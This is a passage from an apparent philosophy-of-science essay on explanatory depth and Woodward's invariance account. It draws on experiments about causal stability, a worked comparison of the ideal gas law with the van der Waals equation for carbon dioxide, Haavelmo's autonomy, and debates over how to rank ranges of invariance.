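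In their first experiment, 182 people recruited online read about invented animals, plants and minerals on another planet. One story was about zelmos, lizard-like animals that seem to get sore antennas from eating yona plants. In an imaginary trial, eating yonas raised the proportion of zelmos with sore antennas by about 40 percentage points. Participants then saw the results of a larger trial, in which half the zelmos drank salty water and half drank fresh water. In the stable version, yonas had roughly the same effect in both groups. In the unstable version, the increase was more than 80 points in the salty-water group and about zero in the fresh-water group, so the average was still about 40.

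Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with claims, for example that eating yonas causes sore antennas in zelmos. They agreed much less in the unstable version. The difference was about the same whether the claim concerned zelmos in general or a single zelmo, and whether its wording was causal or explanatory.

In this experiment the unstable relation also held for only half the animals, so participants may have rated it lower because it covered fewer of them. A second experiment, with 393 participants, varied the share of the population living in the circumstance where the cause worked (30, 50 or 70 percent), again with the same average effect. Participants still preferred the stable relation, and the share made no reliable difference.

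In the third experiment, 201 participants read a realistic medical story in which people who took folate, a B vitamin, for a year ended up with twice the average bone density of people who took a placebo. In one version folate worked equally well for people with either of two equally common gene variants, and in the other it worked for only one variant. When folate worked for both variants, participants agreed more with the claim that it increases bone density, by about half a standard deviation, and were more likely to consider taking it themselves, by about 0.4 standard deviations. They were not significantly more interested in a free brochure or in joining a clinical trial. The researchers had excluded another 119 people who failed a memory check, more than a third of those who took part, so this result deserves some caution.

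Vasilyeva and colleagues say that the expected utility of taking folate was the same in both versions, since participants did not know which variant they had. This is true only if the benefit rises in proportion to bone density. Someone who prefers a certain moderate gain to an even chance of a large one has a good reason to choose the stable version, whatever they think about causation. This problem does not affect the ratings of causal claims.

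These results support Woodward's view that stability affects causal judgment separately from the strength of the effect. They do not settle whether stability is valuable apart from including the right variables, because participants in the unstable versions rated claims that left out the water or the gene, and Hitchcock and Woodward would expect such claims to seem worse. A better test would also ask people to rate a claim that described the effect of yonas with each kind of water. If people rated this claim as highly as the simple claim in the stable version, the result would favour the 2003 solution.

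The preference may develop in childhood. In *It Depends*, Vasilyeva, Murphy and colleagues studied 141 children aged four to seven and found that the children's reliance on stability changed with age.

### Why stable relations help a listener

In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) derive the preference for stable relations from a model in which an explanation is good to the extent that it helps the listener make better decisions. The speaker often does not know what decisions the listener faces, so Harding et al. propose a stand-in called a manipulation game. The listener picks one variable to change and wins if the change would alter whether the fact in question holds. The score is an average over the possible background conditions, weighted by their probabilities.

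Suppose a thatched house catches fire during a drought, where 20 percent of houses have thatched roofs, droughts occur 60 percent of the time, and the two are independent. If a fire requires both, changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought, so a listener who picks the roof scores 0.6. Changing the drought makes a difference only when the roof is thatched, so a listener who picks the drought scores 0.2. A helpful speaker will therefore cite the roof. If either condition were enough to start a fire, the roof would matter only without a drought, scoring 0.4, and the drought would matter only without thatch, scoring 0.8, so the speaker should cite the drought. This matches experiments in which people tend to cite the unusual cause when an outcome requires both causes, and the usual one when either would be enough.

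When a fire requires both, it is better to cite the roof because the background condition it needs is usually present. The model therefore gives a clear reason for valuing stability, but it measures something other than depth. The score depends on how probable the background conditions are, and the value of an explanation depends on what the listener already knows. Woodward, by contrast, holds that whether a claim would survive a given change does not depend on anyone's knowledge.

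The manipulation game also doesn't measure whether a listener knows how much the outcome would change. If the fact to be explained is that a fall took 2.0 seconds, a listener who knows only Galileo's law can win every time by choosing to change the height, on Mars as well as on Earth, so learning Newton's laws would not improve the listener's score. Harding and colleagues suggest that the game could be extended to test whether listeners can answer what-if questions, and a listener who knew Newton's laws should do better in that version.

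## The ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation compared

Newton's formula for falling objects improves on Galileo's law by adding variables. The van der Waals equation relates the same variables as the ideal gas law, the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, but is supposed to hold for more of their values. Hitchcock and Woodward give this example a single sentence, and the argument for it is in Woodward's 2000 paper. Physicists have measured real gases precisely enough to check the argument numerically, and the measurements show that it needs more qualification than Woodward gives it.

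### The two equations

For one mole of gas, the ideal gas law is

PV = RT

where P is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature above absolute zero and R a constant that is the same for every gas. Woodward uses the law to explain the pressure of a gas in a rigid container that someone has connected to a heat source. The law gives the pressure the gas reaches, and also the pressure it would have reached at another temperature or in a container of another size.

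The ideal gas law works best when the molecules are far apart. The physicist Johannes van der Waals corrected it for two effects that matter when they are closer together:

(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

As the textbook section OpenStax's *2.1 Molecular Model of an Ideal Gas* explains, molecules attract one another, which reduces the pressure, and a represents the strength of this attraction. Molecules also take up room, and b is roughly the volume of a mole of them, which leaves V − b for them to move in. Solving for the pressure gives

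P = RT/(V − b) − a/V²

When V is large, both corrections become negligible and the result is the ideal gas law.

Woodward claims that for any given gas, the van der Waals equation holds wherever the ideal gas law does. It also holds in some circumstances where the ideal gas law fails, roughly when attraction between the molecules is important and they fill a large part of the volume. The ideal gas law's range is therefore a proper subset of the van der Waals equation's, so the van der Waals equation passes the subset test, as relativity did against Newtonian mechanics. This comparison doesn't require measuring either range, because on any sensible measure a set is at least as large as a set it contains.

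A generalization can entail another without passing the test. Woodward points out that the conjunction of Mendel's law of segregation and Galileo's law of free fall entails Mendel's law. But the conjunction is not invariant under a wider range of interventions than Mendel's law, since knowing how objects fall doesn't help anyone work out what would happen to the alleles.

### Carbon dioxide at 300 K

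To apply the van der Waals equation to a particular gas, one needs values for a and b. People commonly calculate them from the critical temperature Tc, above which no amount of compression makes the gas condense, and the corresponding pressure Pc. The formulas are a = 27(RTc)²/64Pc and b = RTc/8Pc. Span and Wagner (1996), in *A New Equation of State for Carbon Dioxide Covering the Fluid Region*, put the critical point of carbon dioxide at 304.13 K and 73.77 bar, which makes a about 3.66 bar L²/mol² and b about 0.0428 L/mol.

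Suppose we keep a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 K and change its volume with a piston. At 25 litres, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 0.998 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 0.994, a difference of about 0.4 percent. At half a litre, they give 49.9 and 39.9 bar.

Span and Wagner's tables show that the van der Waals equation is more accurate here. They fitted an equation to the best available measurements of carbon dioxide, and they estimate that it gives densities to within 0.05 percent at pressures up to 300 bar and temperatures up to 523 K. Lemmon, Harvey and Hellmann (2026), in *Alternative Fundamental Equation of State for Fluid Carbon Dioxide*, call it the current reference formulation, and their own new equation performs similarly for most purposes. Interpolating in Span and Wagner's tables gives a pressure of about 38.7 bar at half a litre. The ideal gas law gives a pressure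 29 percent too high, and the van der Waals equation gives one 3 percent too high.

| Volume at 300 K (L/mol) | Actual pressure (bar) | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.82 | 1 | 1.005 | 1.001 |
| 2.369 | 10 | 10.5 | 10.1 |
| 0.694 | 30 | 35.9 | 30.7 |
| 0.479 | 40 | 52.1 | 41.3 |
| 0.241 | 60 | 103 | 63 |
| 0.164 (condensation begins) | 67.1 | 152 | 70 |
| 0.0508 (liquid) | 150 | 491 | about 1,700 |
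| 0.0405 (liquid) | 750 | 616 | no answer |

The van der Waals equation is also more accurate when the volume stays at half a litre and the temperature changes. Heating the gas from 300 K to about 354 K raises the actual pressure by 11.3 bar, to 50 bar. The ideal gas law implies a rise of 8.9 bar and the van der Waals equation a rise of 9.8 bar. The improvement is smaller than the table might suggest. The van der Waals equation gives both pressures to within about 3 percent, but its figure for the change is 13 percent too low.

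### Questions about condensation

According to the ideal gas law, halving the volume at a constant temperature always doubles the pressure. Carbon dioxide at 300 K stops behaving even roughly like this at 67.1 bar, where it begins to condense. Further compression turns more of the gas into liquid without raising the pressure, until only liquid is left at 0.065 L/mol.

The van der Waals equation doesn't quite describe this either. At 300 K it implies that as the volume increases from about 0.113 to 0.148 L/mol, the pressure rises from about 69 to 70 bar. No substance behaves like this in equilibrium, since a gas whose pressure rose as it expanded would go on expanding. Physicists therefore replace this part of the curve, and some on either side, with a horizontal line that represents condensation. James Clerk Maxwell's rule sets the line at the height where the areas between it and the curve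 are equal above and below. For carbon dioxide at 300 K, the line lies at about 70 bar and runs from about 0.17 L/mol down to about 0.10. The predicted pressure and starting volume are close to the real ones, but the predicted volume of the liquid is far too large.

With this addition, the van der Waals equation gives at least roughly correct answers to several what-if questions that the ideal gas law gets badly wrong or does not address:

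- What would the pressure be if someone compressed the gas to half a litre? About 40 bar.
- Would the gas condense if someone went on compressing it at 300 K? Yes, at about 70 bar.
- Would it condense if someone first heated it to 310 K? No, however much they compressed it.
- What would the pressure at half a litre be if the molecules attracted one another half as strongly? About 47 bar.

The third answer is not very impressive, because we chose a and b to give the right critical temperature, but the ideal gas law has no critical temperature.

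Woodward says that the van der Waals equation can explain phenomena involving changes between gas and liquid. It would be more accurate to credit the equation together with Maxwell's rule, since the equation alone is false where the two phases coexist. The comparison is still fair to the ideal gas law, because adding Maxwell's rule to that law would change nothing, as its curve has no rising stretch to replace.

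The equation also fails near the critical point, where the rising stretch shrinks to a single point. There, V = 3b, RT = 8a/27b and P = a/27b², so a and b cancel and PV/RT is 3/8, or 0.375, for every gas. Span and Wagner's values give about 0.275 for carbon dioxide. Our a and b give the right critical temperature and pressure, so the error is entirely in the volume, which comes out at 0.128 L/mol instead of 0.094. Other values of a and b could correct the volume, but only by making the temperature or the pressure wrong.

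### A point where the ideal gas law is exact

None of these failures refutes the subset claim, because the ideal gas law fails in the same places. The liquid poses a more serious problem for the claim. At 0.0508 L/mol, the ideal gas law gives about three times the actual pressure and the van der Waals equation about eleven times. The van der Waals figure is so high because this volume is only slightly larger than b, so the equation divides by a very small number. The equation also implies that no finite pressure could compress carbon dioxide to b, but real carbon dioxide reaches b at about 500 bar.

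The ideal gas law still gives too high a pressure at 500 bar, but by 750 bar it gives too low a pressure. At around 600 bar, therefore, PV = RT is exactly true of liquid carbon dioxide. The volume there is about 0.042 L/mol, which is less than b, so the van der Waals equation gives no meaningful pressure. Taken literally, the subset claim is therefore false, because the ideal gas law holds when the gas is compressed to this volume and the van der Waals equation does not.

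This success is a coincidence, like that of the altered version of Galileo's law that was right at 5 and 10 metres. Between 500 and 750 bar, the volume shrinks by 5.3 percent. According to the ideal gas law, this should raise the pressure by 33 bar, but the pressure actually rises by 250 bar. Hitchcock and Woodward compare such generalizations to a broken watch, which is exactly right twice a day. Their neighbourhood requirement excludes this case if the law must also get changes in pressure approximately right. To apply the subset test sensibly, we should compare the unbroken ranges over which each equation holds, starting from the gas's actual state, and ignore isolated successes elsewhere.

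### The tolerance decides the verdict

The range over which each equation holds depends on how much error one tolerates, as with the Newtonian formula for the heat. If "holds" meant "is exactly true", neither equation would have a range worth comparing. At 300 K, the two equations agree only at a volume of 0.060 L/mol, where both give about 413 bar and the actual pressure is less than 150 bar.

At 300 K, the ideal gas law holds to within 5 percent up to a pressure of about 9.5 bar, while the van der Waals equation holds to within 5 percent until the gas condenses. With a tolerance of 1 percent, the ideal gas law holds up to about 2 bar and the van der Waals equation up to about 14 bar. The van der Waals equation has the wider range at both tolerances, as Woodward claims.

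At 700 K, however, the result depends on the tolerance. Carbon dioxide is nearly an ideal gas at this temperature because the effects of attraction and molecular size almost cancel. At 50 bar, the ideal gas law is wrong by only 0.04 percent, while the van der Waals equation is wrong by 1.5 percent. The van der Waals equation also implies that the two effects cancel in a dilute gas, but at a temperature of a/Rb, which is about 1,030 K for carbon dioxide.

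The following table shows the approximate pressure up to which each equation's calculated pressure stays within the stated error. The limits are interpolated from Span and Wagner's tables.

| Error allowed | Ideal gas law, 300 K | Van der Waals, 300 K | Ideal gas law, 700 K | Van der Waals, 700 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 bar | 14 bar | 180 bar | 32 bar |
| 5% | 9.5 bar | 67 bar (condensation) | 360 bar | 175 bar |
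| 10% | 18 bar | 67 bar (condensation) | 520 bar | over 1,000 bar |

With a tolerance of 10 percent, the van der Waals equation has the wider range at both temperatures. With a tolerance of 5 or 1 percent, it has the wider range at 300 K and the narrower one at 700 K, so neither range contains the other and the subset test is inconclusive. The neighbourhood requirement doesn't help, because the ideal gas law's success at 700 K extends over hundreds of bars rather than being isolated. The law also gets changes in pressure nearly right. Heating the gas at a fixed volume from 700 K and 50 bar to 800 K raises the pressure by 7.5 bar, and the ideal gas law implies a rise of 7.1 bar.

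Choosing a and b to fit dilute carbon dioxide does not rescue the subset claim. Values of about 5.2 and 0.087 would make the van der Waals equation nearly exact for the dilute gas at both 300 K and 700 K. But at 300 K and 0.164 L/mol, where condensation begins, the equation would then give about twice the actual pressure. Letting a and b vary with temperature would avoid this, but would produce a different and more complicated equation.

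Woodward's claim therefore seems best read as one about moderate accuracy. Someone who wants to know roughly how carbon dioxide behaves when compressed, heated or condensed can answer more questions with the van der Waals equation, so on this reading it explains more deeply. An engineer who works only with hot gas and needs the pressure to within 1 percent would do better with the ideal gas law. Calling one equation "more invariant" is incomplete until someone chooses a tolerance, but measurement then settles the conditions under which each equation holds to within that tolerance, so depth isn't a matter of taste.

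### Constants that differ from gas to gas

The ideal gas law has another apparent advantage. It uses the same constant for helium, oxygen and uranium hexafluoride, whereas physicists have to determine the van der Waals constants a and b by experiment for each gas. Once we set a to 3.66 and b to 0.0428, the van der Waals equation applies only to carbon dioxide.

On Hitchcock and Woodward's account, this does not count against its depth, because it concerns scope, the number or variety of systems that a generalization applies to. Woodward's example is Hooke's law for one particular kind of spring, whose stiffness appears in the law as a fixed number. The law has a narrow scope because most other springs have a different stiffness. But it may hold under a wide range of changes to how far this spring is stretched, which are the changes that matter for explaining the force the spring exerts. Woodward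 says the law could be highly invariant even if only one spring in the universe obeyed it.

To explain the pressure in a particular cylinder of carbon dioxide, we need to know what would happen if someone changed the gas's volume or temperature. How helium would behave is a question about a different system. Woodward notes that there may be no well-defined way to change a plastic spring into a copper one, and it is equally unclear what it would mean to turn this sample of carbon dioxide into helium. We could easily replace the gas in the cylinder, but that would give us a new sample rather than change the old one.

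It matters whether a and b stay the same when someone changes the volume or temperature of the same gas. If every volume needed its own value of a, the equation would fit all the data, but we couldn't use it to answer what-if questions. We can check whether a is constant by keeping b at 0.0428 and calculating the value of a that gives the right pressure at 300 K. That value is about 4.1 at 1 bar and 3.7 when condensation begins, but more than 7 in the liquid at 150 bar. So a stays roughly constant throughout the gas but not in the liquid.

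Span and Wagner's equation is an empirical formula whose mathematical form they chose to fit the data. It covers both gas and liquid, up to 1,100 K and 8,000 bar, and is far more accurate than the van der Waals equation. The subset test therefore implies, awkwardly, that Span and Wagner's equation explains the pressure of carbon dioxide more deeply. Many people would say the opposite, because the van der Waals equation shows how the pressure depends on the molecules' size and the attraction between them.

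Hitchcock and Woodward could reply that a and b are explanans variables too. It makes sense to ask what the pressure would be if the molecules attracted one another less, even if nobody could bring this about. We can answer that question with the van der Waals equation but not with Span and Wagner's, so neither equation's range of invariance contains the other's. But this reply works only if a measures the attraction. At half a litre, the value of a that gives the right pressure falls from about 3.95 at 300 K to 3.6 at 354 K, although heating the gas should hardly change the forces between its molecules. Stronger attraction probably would lower the pressure, as the equation implies, but the equation gives only a rough estimate of how much.

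## What makes one range wider than another

The ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation predict different pressures for the same gas, so measurement can distinguish them. But two models can fit every observation equally well and still differ in their range of invariance. Woodward's 1997 paper in *Philosophy of Science* gives an example from a textbook by the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan.

### Two models that fit the same data

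The example has four variables, two of which affect each other:

X3 = b31X1 + b34X4 + U
X4 = b42X2 + b43X3 + V

U and V stand for unknown sources of error. Woodward leaves the variables abstract, but suppose that X3 and X4 are the hours a week that two friends, Ann and Ben, spend exercising. X1 is Ann's enthusiasm, the number of hours she would do if Ben did none, and X2 is the same for Ben. Let b31 and b42 be 1, b34 and b43 be 0.5, and the errors be 0. Each friend then adds half an hour for every hour the other does. If X1 and X2 are both 1, Ann and Ben each exercise for 2 hours, since 2 = 1 + 0.5 × 2.

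Substituting each equation into the other gives what economists call the reduced form, in which Ann's and Ben's hours depend only on X1 and X2:

X3 = a31X1 + a32X2
X4 = a41X1 + a42X2

With Δ = 1 − b34b43, the new coefficients are a31 = b31/Δ, a32 = b34b42/Δ, a41 = b43b31/Δ and a42 = b42/Δ. Here Δ is 0.75, so the coefficients are 1.33, 0.67, 0.67 and 1.33, and each friend again exercises for 2 hours. If Ann's enthusiasm rises to 2, both models give 3.33 hours for Ann and 2.67 for Ben. As long as nobody interfered with the friends' hours directly, nobody could use records of the four variables to tell the two models apart, however long the records ran.

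Now suppose a doctor gets Ann to exercise for 4 hours a week, without affecting Ben in any other way. According to the original model, Ben will do 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 hours. According to the reduced form, he will still do 2, because the doctor has not changed X1 or X2. Ann's equation no longer applies in either model, because the doctor now determines her hours, but in the original model one can drop it and keep Ben's.

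The models also differ if Ben stops responding to Ann, so that b43 becomes 0. This changes only one of the four coefficients in the original model, but all four in the reduced form, from 1.33, 0.67, 0.67 and 1.33 to 1, 0.5, 0 and 1. Someone who knew only the reduced form could not work out the new values.

| Change | Original model (Ann, Ben) | Reduced form (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
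| Ann's enthusiasm rises to 2 | 3.33, 2.67 | 3.33, 2.67 |
| Doctor sets Ann's hours to 4 | 4, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Ben stops responding to Ann | 1.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the friends do respond to each other's hours, the original model is right in every row. Both it and the reduced form hold when X1 or X2 changes, but only the original model holds when someone intervenes on X3 or X4. The original model therefore passes the subset test, and Woodward concludes that it explains more deeply.

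In the last row, where Ben stops responding, his equation in the original model also becomes false until someone changes b43 to 0. But Ann's equation still holds and correctly gives 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 hours, whereas both equations of the reduced form fail.

Woodward calls this second kind of stability coefficient invariance, meaning that one can change each coefficient without changing the others. He defends it by arguing that each term in a correct model should represent a separate mechanism, so that the system behaves to some extent like a machine with independently changeable parts. He does not claim that every real system is like this. If Ben responded to Ann only because she responded to him, nobody could change b34 without changing b43. Each friend would still influence the other, so coefficient invariance seems too strict a test of whether a causal relation exists.

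The ranking also depends on the facts about Ann and Ben rather than on the form of the equations. Suppose neither friend cares how long the other exercises, but each finds the other's enthusiasm infectious. The reduced form then describes the real structure, and the doctor's intervention leaves Ben at 2 hours. If Ann's enthusiasm stopped affecting Ben, only a41 would change in the reduced form. In the original model, three coefficients would change: b43 would fall to 0, and b31 and b42 would rise to 1.33. Woodward holds that among models that fit the same data, at most one can be invariant in both ways. Finding out which one requires intervening on the system or already knowing a good deal about it.

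### Haavelmo's measure of autonomy

Woodward's argument follows Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), which is also the source of the car throttle example. Haavelmo asked why economists need a system of equations if they only ever observe one outcome. In the case of Ann and Ben, for example, "Ann does 2 hours and Ben does 2 hours" is simpler than either model and just as accurate. Haavelmo answered that such a statement holds only while all the relations that produce the outcome stay the same.

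One of his own examples shows how badly a derived relation can mislead. In a simplified economy, prices rise in proportion to the amount by which investment exceeds saving. Suppose that for some years the banks raise their interest rate whenever they notice such an excess, and lower it when saving exceeds investment. Prices then rise whenever the interest rate is rising, and a government that relied on this pattern might try to stop inflation by having the banks cut their rate. But the lower rate would encourage borrowing and discourage saving, so prices would rise faster. The pattern depends on the banks' policy and breaks down when they change it.

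Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the extent that it would survive changes of this kind, and he proposed a way to measure autonomy. Let Ω be a class of possible structures of the economy, broad enough that at least one of them would approximately describe the economy in any practically conceivable situation. Each part of Ω has a size, and the only requirement is that a part is at least as large as any part it contains. A relation is more autonomous the larger the part of Ω in which it holds, compared with the whole.

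Suppose Ω contains just four structures of equal size, in which both friends respond to each other, only Ann responds, only Ben responds, or neither does. Ann's original equation has an autonomy of one half, because it holds in the two structures where she responds to Ben. Her reduced-form equation has an autonomy of one quarter, because it holds only in the structure where both respond.

Woodward points out that Haavelmo doesn't explain how to determine these sizes. Haavelmo offers "importance" and "credibility" as alternative names for size, and they can lead to very different results. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that Ann will stop responding and, independently, a 1 percent chance that Ben will. If size means probability, Ann's original equation scores 0.6 and her reduced-form equation 0.594, so the large difference between them almost disappears. The original equation still scores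 higher, as Haavelmo's one requirement guarantees, but the requirement doesn't determine how much higher, or how to rank two relations that hold in different parts of Ω.

The contents of Ω are also open to dispute. Haavelmo says that a relation derived from several others can never be more autonomous than any of them, because it holds only where they all do. This is true of the four structures above. But if Ω also included a structure in which Ann responded to Ben's enthusiasm rather than to his hours, her reduced-form equation could hold where her original equation failed. Haavelmo accepts that a derived equation might hold for some other reason, but he assigns that case to a different model.

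He did not think mathematics could settle any of this. He called autonomy a "highly relative" concept, since one can perhaps derive any system of relations from a still more basic one, and he described the search for autonomous relations as an art that requires factual knowledge. He also warned against judging autonomy by how long a relation has lasted, because a fragile relation can last for decades if nothing disturbs it.

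### Counting interventions

The subset test doesn't need a measure of size, but it leaves many pairs of generalizations unranked, such as the two explanations of Kepler's law. Woodward adds that even when the test applies, it shows only that one range is larger than another, not that either is large.

A relation that survived every possible change would at least have a range that includes all the others. *Against All Likelihood* (2026), which also orders invariances by inclusion, asks whether any such relations exist and cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's doubts. People once thought it necessary that every event has a cause and that space has constant curvature, but they gave up the first belief after quantum mechanics and the second after general relativity.

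If every conceivable change counts, the test doesn't even rank laws above accidents. In *Laws, counterfactuals, stability, and degrees of lawhood*, Marc Lange (1999) argues that the invariance of laws differs from that of accidents in kind, not degree, and that a law's range is not broader in any straightforward sense. For example, if gravity had been slightly stronger, the coins in Clinton's pocket would still all have been dimes, but Newton's law with its present constant would have been false, so the law's range does not contain the accident's. Hitchcock and Woodward can avoid this result because the generalization about the dimes survives no testing intervention and is therefore excluded from the comparison.

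In *Invariance and Explanatory Depth*, a talk at a congress in Montréal, Alexandre Marcellesi (2012), a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, argued that the remaining pairs can't be ranked by counting how many interventions each generalization survives. Hitchcock and Woodward's account covers merely possible interventions as well as actual ones. Marcellesi assumes, following David Lewis, that the space of possibilities has no gaps, so that for any possible intervention there are others as similar to it as one likes. If a generalization about a car's gearbox holds when the driver moves the stick into third with a certain movement of the hand, it also holds under infinitely many slightly different movements. Every explanatory generalization therefore survives infinitely many interventions, so their number can't make one generalization deeper than another.

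Counting gears rather than hand movements does not answer the objection, even though it would rank a generalization that is right about all five gears above one that is right about only three. Hitchcock and Woodward think it can matter how a variable gets its value, as when someone waters a plant with a high-pressure hose, so it is reasonable for Marcellesi to count different movements separately. Counting values also fails for continuous variables, because there are as many possible amounts of water between 1 and 2 litres as between 1 and 10.5. And if values were counted, the altered version of Galileo's law would rank higher because of its isolated successes.

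Marcellesi's argument doesn't affect the subset test, because one infinite set can contain another. Falls of less than 100 metres include all falls of less than 10 metres as well as longer ones, although both ranges contain infinitely many possible heights.

It also doesn't rule out measuring a range by its length. *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth* (2019) reads Hitchcock and Woodward as allowing one to compare two generalizations by the ranges of values over which they hold, the topology of those ranges, and their accuracy within them. By length, a range from 1 to 10.5 litres is slightly wider than one from 6 to 15.

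Comparing ranges by length is difficult because length depends on the choice of scale. Suppose a mole of gas occupies 1.5 litres, and that one equation holds for volumes from 0.5 to 2 litres and another from 1 to 4. Measured by volume, the ranges are 1.5 and 3 litres long, so the second equation has twice the range of the first. But we could describe the same compressions and expansions by the gas's density. The first equation then holds from 0.5 to 2 moles per litre and the second from 0.25 to 1, so the second has half the range of the first. On a logarithmic scale the two ranges are equal, because each covers a fourfold change.

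Nothing about the gas makes one of these scales the right one for measuring depth. The problem gets worse when the ranges concern different variables, since litres of water and hours of sunlight have no common unit. A change of scale can't affect the subset test, because a range that contains another when we measure volume also contains it when we measure density.

### Changes that matter more to a science

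Woodward goes beyond the subset test by giving some changes more weight than others. He argues in his 2000 paper that scientists in each field regard certain changes as especially important, and treat generalizations that continue to hold under them as more fundamental.

His example from physics is symmetry. Physicists expect a fundamental law to still hold if someone moves or rotates the whole system, repeats the experiment at another time, or sets everything moving at a constant velocity. Newton's law of gravitation still holds when the system is moved, because it depends only on the masses of bodies and the distances between them. Aristotle, on a common interpretation, thought that falling objects move towards a particular place, where the centre of the earth happens to be. If someone moved the earth and everything on it a million kilometres, Newton's law implies that a dropped stone would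 still fall to the ground, while Aristotle's implies that it would head for the place where the earth used to be.

Moving the whole system changes only background conditions, since it leaves the masses and distances in Newton's law unchanged. The rule that nothing can accelerate past the speed of light holds under all such changes, yet Woodward does not count it as explanatory. Symmetry is therefore more useful as a condition that any fundamental law must meet than as a way to rank the laws that meet it.

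In economics the important changes are those in prices, incentives and information. Woodward's example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation was high, which held in many Western countries from the mid-nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century. If the relation had held under interventions on inflation, governments could have reduced unemployment by letting prices rise. The economist Robert Lucas argued that it would not, because higher inflation creates jobs only while employers or workers mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of what they themselves sell. Once they realise all prices are going up, or come to expect it, unemployment returns to its earlier level. If Lucas is right, the Phillips curve fails under a change in what people know, and economists will not accept it as a basic principle.

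Giving some changes more weight in this way seems to make depth relative to a discipline. Suppose one generalization about how much people spend holds when prices change but fails when people take a drug that makes them impulsive, and another does the reverse. An economist would say the first is deeper, and a psychiatrist might well say the second is. On Woodward's view, there seems to be no further fact about which of them is right.

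Woodward would presumably reply that a discipline's priorities are not arbitrary, since he bases them on very general discoveries about which relations have proved stable, and under which changes. Such priorities can change with the evidence. Physicists used to expect every fundamental law to hold in a mirror image of the world, but experiments published in 1957 showed that the weak nuclear force violates this symmetry. Physicists then stopped requiring mirror symmetry of all fundamental laws, rather than concluding that laws describing the weak force must be shallow.

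This answers the objection that importance is a matter of taste, but not the objection that it varies between disciplines. The economist and the psychiatrist could both have good evidence for their priorities and still agree about which changes each generalization survives, which is what someone needs to know to use it. Woodward writes, in a 2003 passage quoted in *Against All Likelihood*, that calling a relation invariant is saying "something incomplete" until one specifies the changes. It seems best to treat depth the same way when neither range contains the other. For example, "deeper with respect to changes in prices" is a clear claim that evidence can settle, which "deeper" by itself may not be.

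### Variety

Marcellesi also considers the proposal that a range is wider if the interventions in it are more varied. This fits the clearest examples. Newton's laws cover changes in a planet's mass and radius as well as in the height of a fall, and the original model of Ann and Ben covers changes in their hours as well as in their enthusiasm. The proposal also avoids the problem with counting, because infinitely many similar hand movements can belong to one kind.

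Marcellesi rejects both importance and variety because of a case about water in a freezer, in which the generalization with the less varied and no more important range seems to explain better. Even without that case, the examples that support variety don't show that it adds anything to the subset test, which already gives the same ranking.

Two ranges can overlap without either containing the other. Suppose one equation for a plant's height holds for any amount of water from 5 to 50 litres, but only at the present temperature and with the present light and fertilizer. Another holds only from 9 to 11 litres, but also allows for small changes in temperature, light and fertilizer, so it covers four kinds of change instead of one. The first equation is more useful to a grower who expects a drought, and the second to one who wants to know what the plant's height depends on. Hitchcock and Woodward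 would have some reason to prefer the second, since they attach importance to including variables that a rival leaves out. But they do not discuss cases where adding variables means giving up most of the range of an existing one.

The number of kinds also depends on how finely one divides them. The original equation has one water variable, the equation that treats each of the twenty weeks separately has twenty, and one that treated each day separately would have 140. It would be strange to count the daily equation as seven times as varied as the weekly one. Counting one kind of change for each mechanism instead would fit Woodward's defence of coefficient invariance, but mechanisms can also be divided into parts. Water is a raw material for photosynthesis, carries nutrients up from the roots and keeps the plant's cells firm, so a change in the amount of water could count as one kind of change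 or as three.

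## Range of invariance and the number of systems covered

Hitchcock and Woodward think that deeper explanations use generalizations that are more general, and that the generality that matters concerns other possible states of the system whose behaviour one wants to explain. The comparisons so far have all concerned changes to a single system, such as one plant, one mole of gas or one pair of friends. Many philosophers agree that deeper explanations are more general, but they have looked for depth in the number of systems a generalization covers. On their view, Newton's laws explain the fall of a stone deeply because the same laws apply to the moon, the planets and the tides.

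Suppose that every tomato plant in a large greenhouse gets 10 litres of water and grows to 50 centimetres. A grower could use this regularity to predict the height of thousands of plants, and perhaps the height a plant outside would have reached if it had been grown there. But the regularity implies nothing about how tall any of these plants would have been with 12 litres. Adding greenhouses run the same way would increase its scope without changing this. Like Woodward's law for a single kind of spring, an equation relating one plant's height to the water it gets has almost no scope, but a grower could use it to work out how tall that plant would have been with 12 litres.

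### Hempel and expectation

Hempel took laws to be universal statements, and in one sense all universal statements are equally general. "All ravens are black" implies of everything, including the moon, that if it is a raven, it is black. Scope avoids this problem by counting only the things that satisfy the "if" part. Hitchcock and Woodward object that scope, so defined, has little to do with what Hempel thought an explanation achieves. He held that an explanation shows that the event was to be expected, given the laws and the circumstances. A law that covers only a few systems does this as well as one that covers the whole universe, provided it covers the system in question.

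Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, makes the same point with an example about the planets. Someone who knows the planets' positions and momenta at one time could explain their arrangement at a later time using Newton's laws, Kepler's laws, or the statement that the first arrangement is always followed by the second. If we take all three to be true, they make the later arrangement equally certain, although Newton's laws intuitively give the deepest explanation. Weslake suggests that Hempel's followers could rank the three by the range of possible events that each could explain. This gives the right order, but the idea of expectation doesn't explain why a law should explain this event better because it can also be used to explain others.

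Hitchcock and Woodward's account gives the same order for a different reason. The bare statement implies nothing about other starting arrangements, so it is not invariant under any testing intervention and explains nothing. If someone doubled the sun's mass, Newton's laws would still hold, but Kepler's third law, with its present constant, would not.

Scope can also increase without an increase in depth. Hitchcock and Woodward join Galileo's law to the Boyle-Charles law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The combined law applies to both gases and falling objects, but it adds nothing about what the time of a fall depends on. The same is true of the conjunction of Galileo's law with Mendel's.

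This example is a weaker objection to valuing scope than it looks. Weslake, who thinks one kind of generality contributes to depth, excludes explanations that contain redundant information, and anyone who values scope could do the same. The part of the joint law about gases would then not count toward depth when the question is about a falling object.

### Explaining a law

The joint law also illustrates a problem that Hempel and Paul Oppenheim acknowledged in a footnote in 1948. Scientists explain laws as well as events, and on Hempel's model they do this by deduction. Galileo's law can be deduced approximately from Newton's laws, which explain it, but it can also be deduced from the joint law, which doesn't explain it because Galileo's law is one half of the joint law. Hempel and Oppenheim did not know how to rule out the second deduction while keeping the first.

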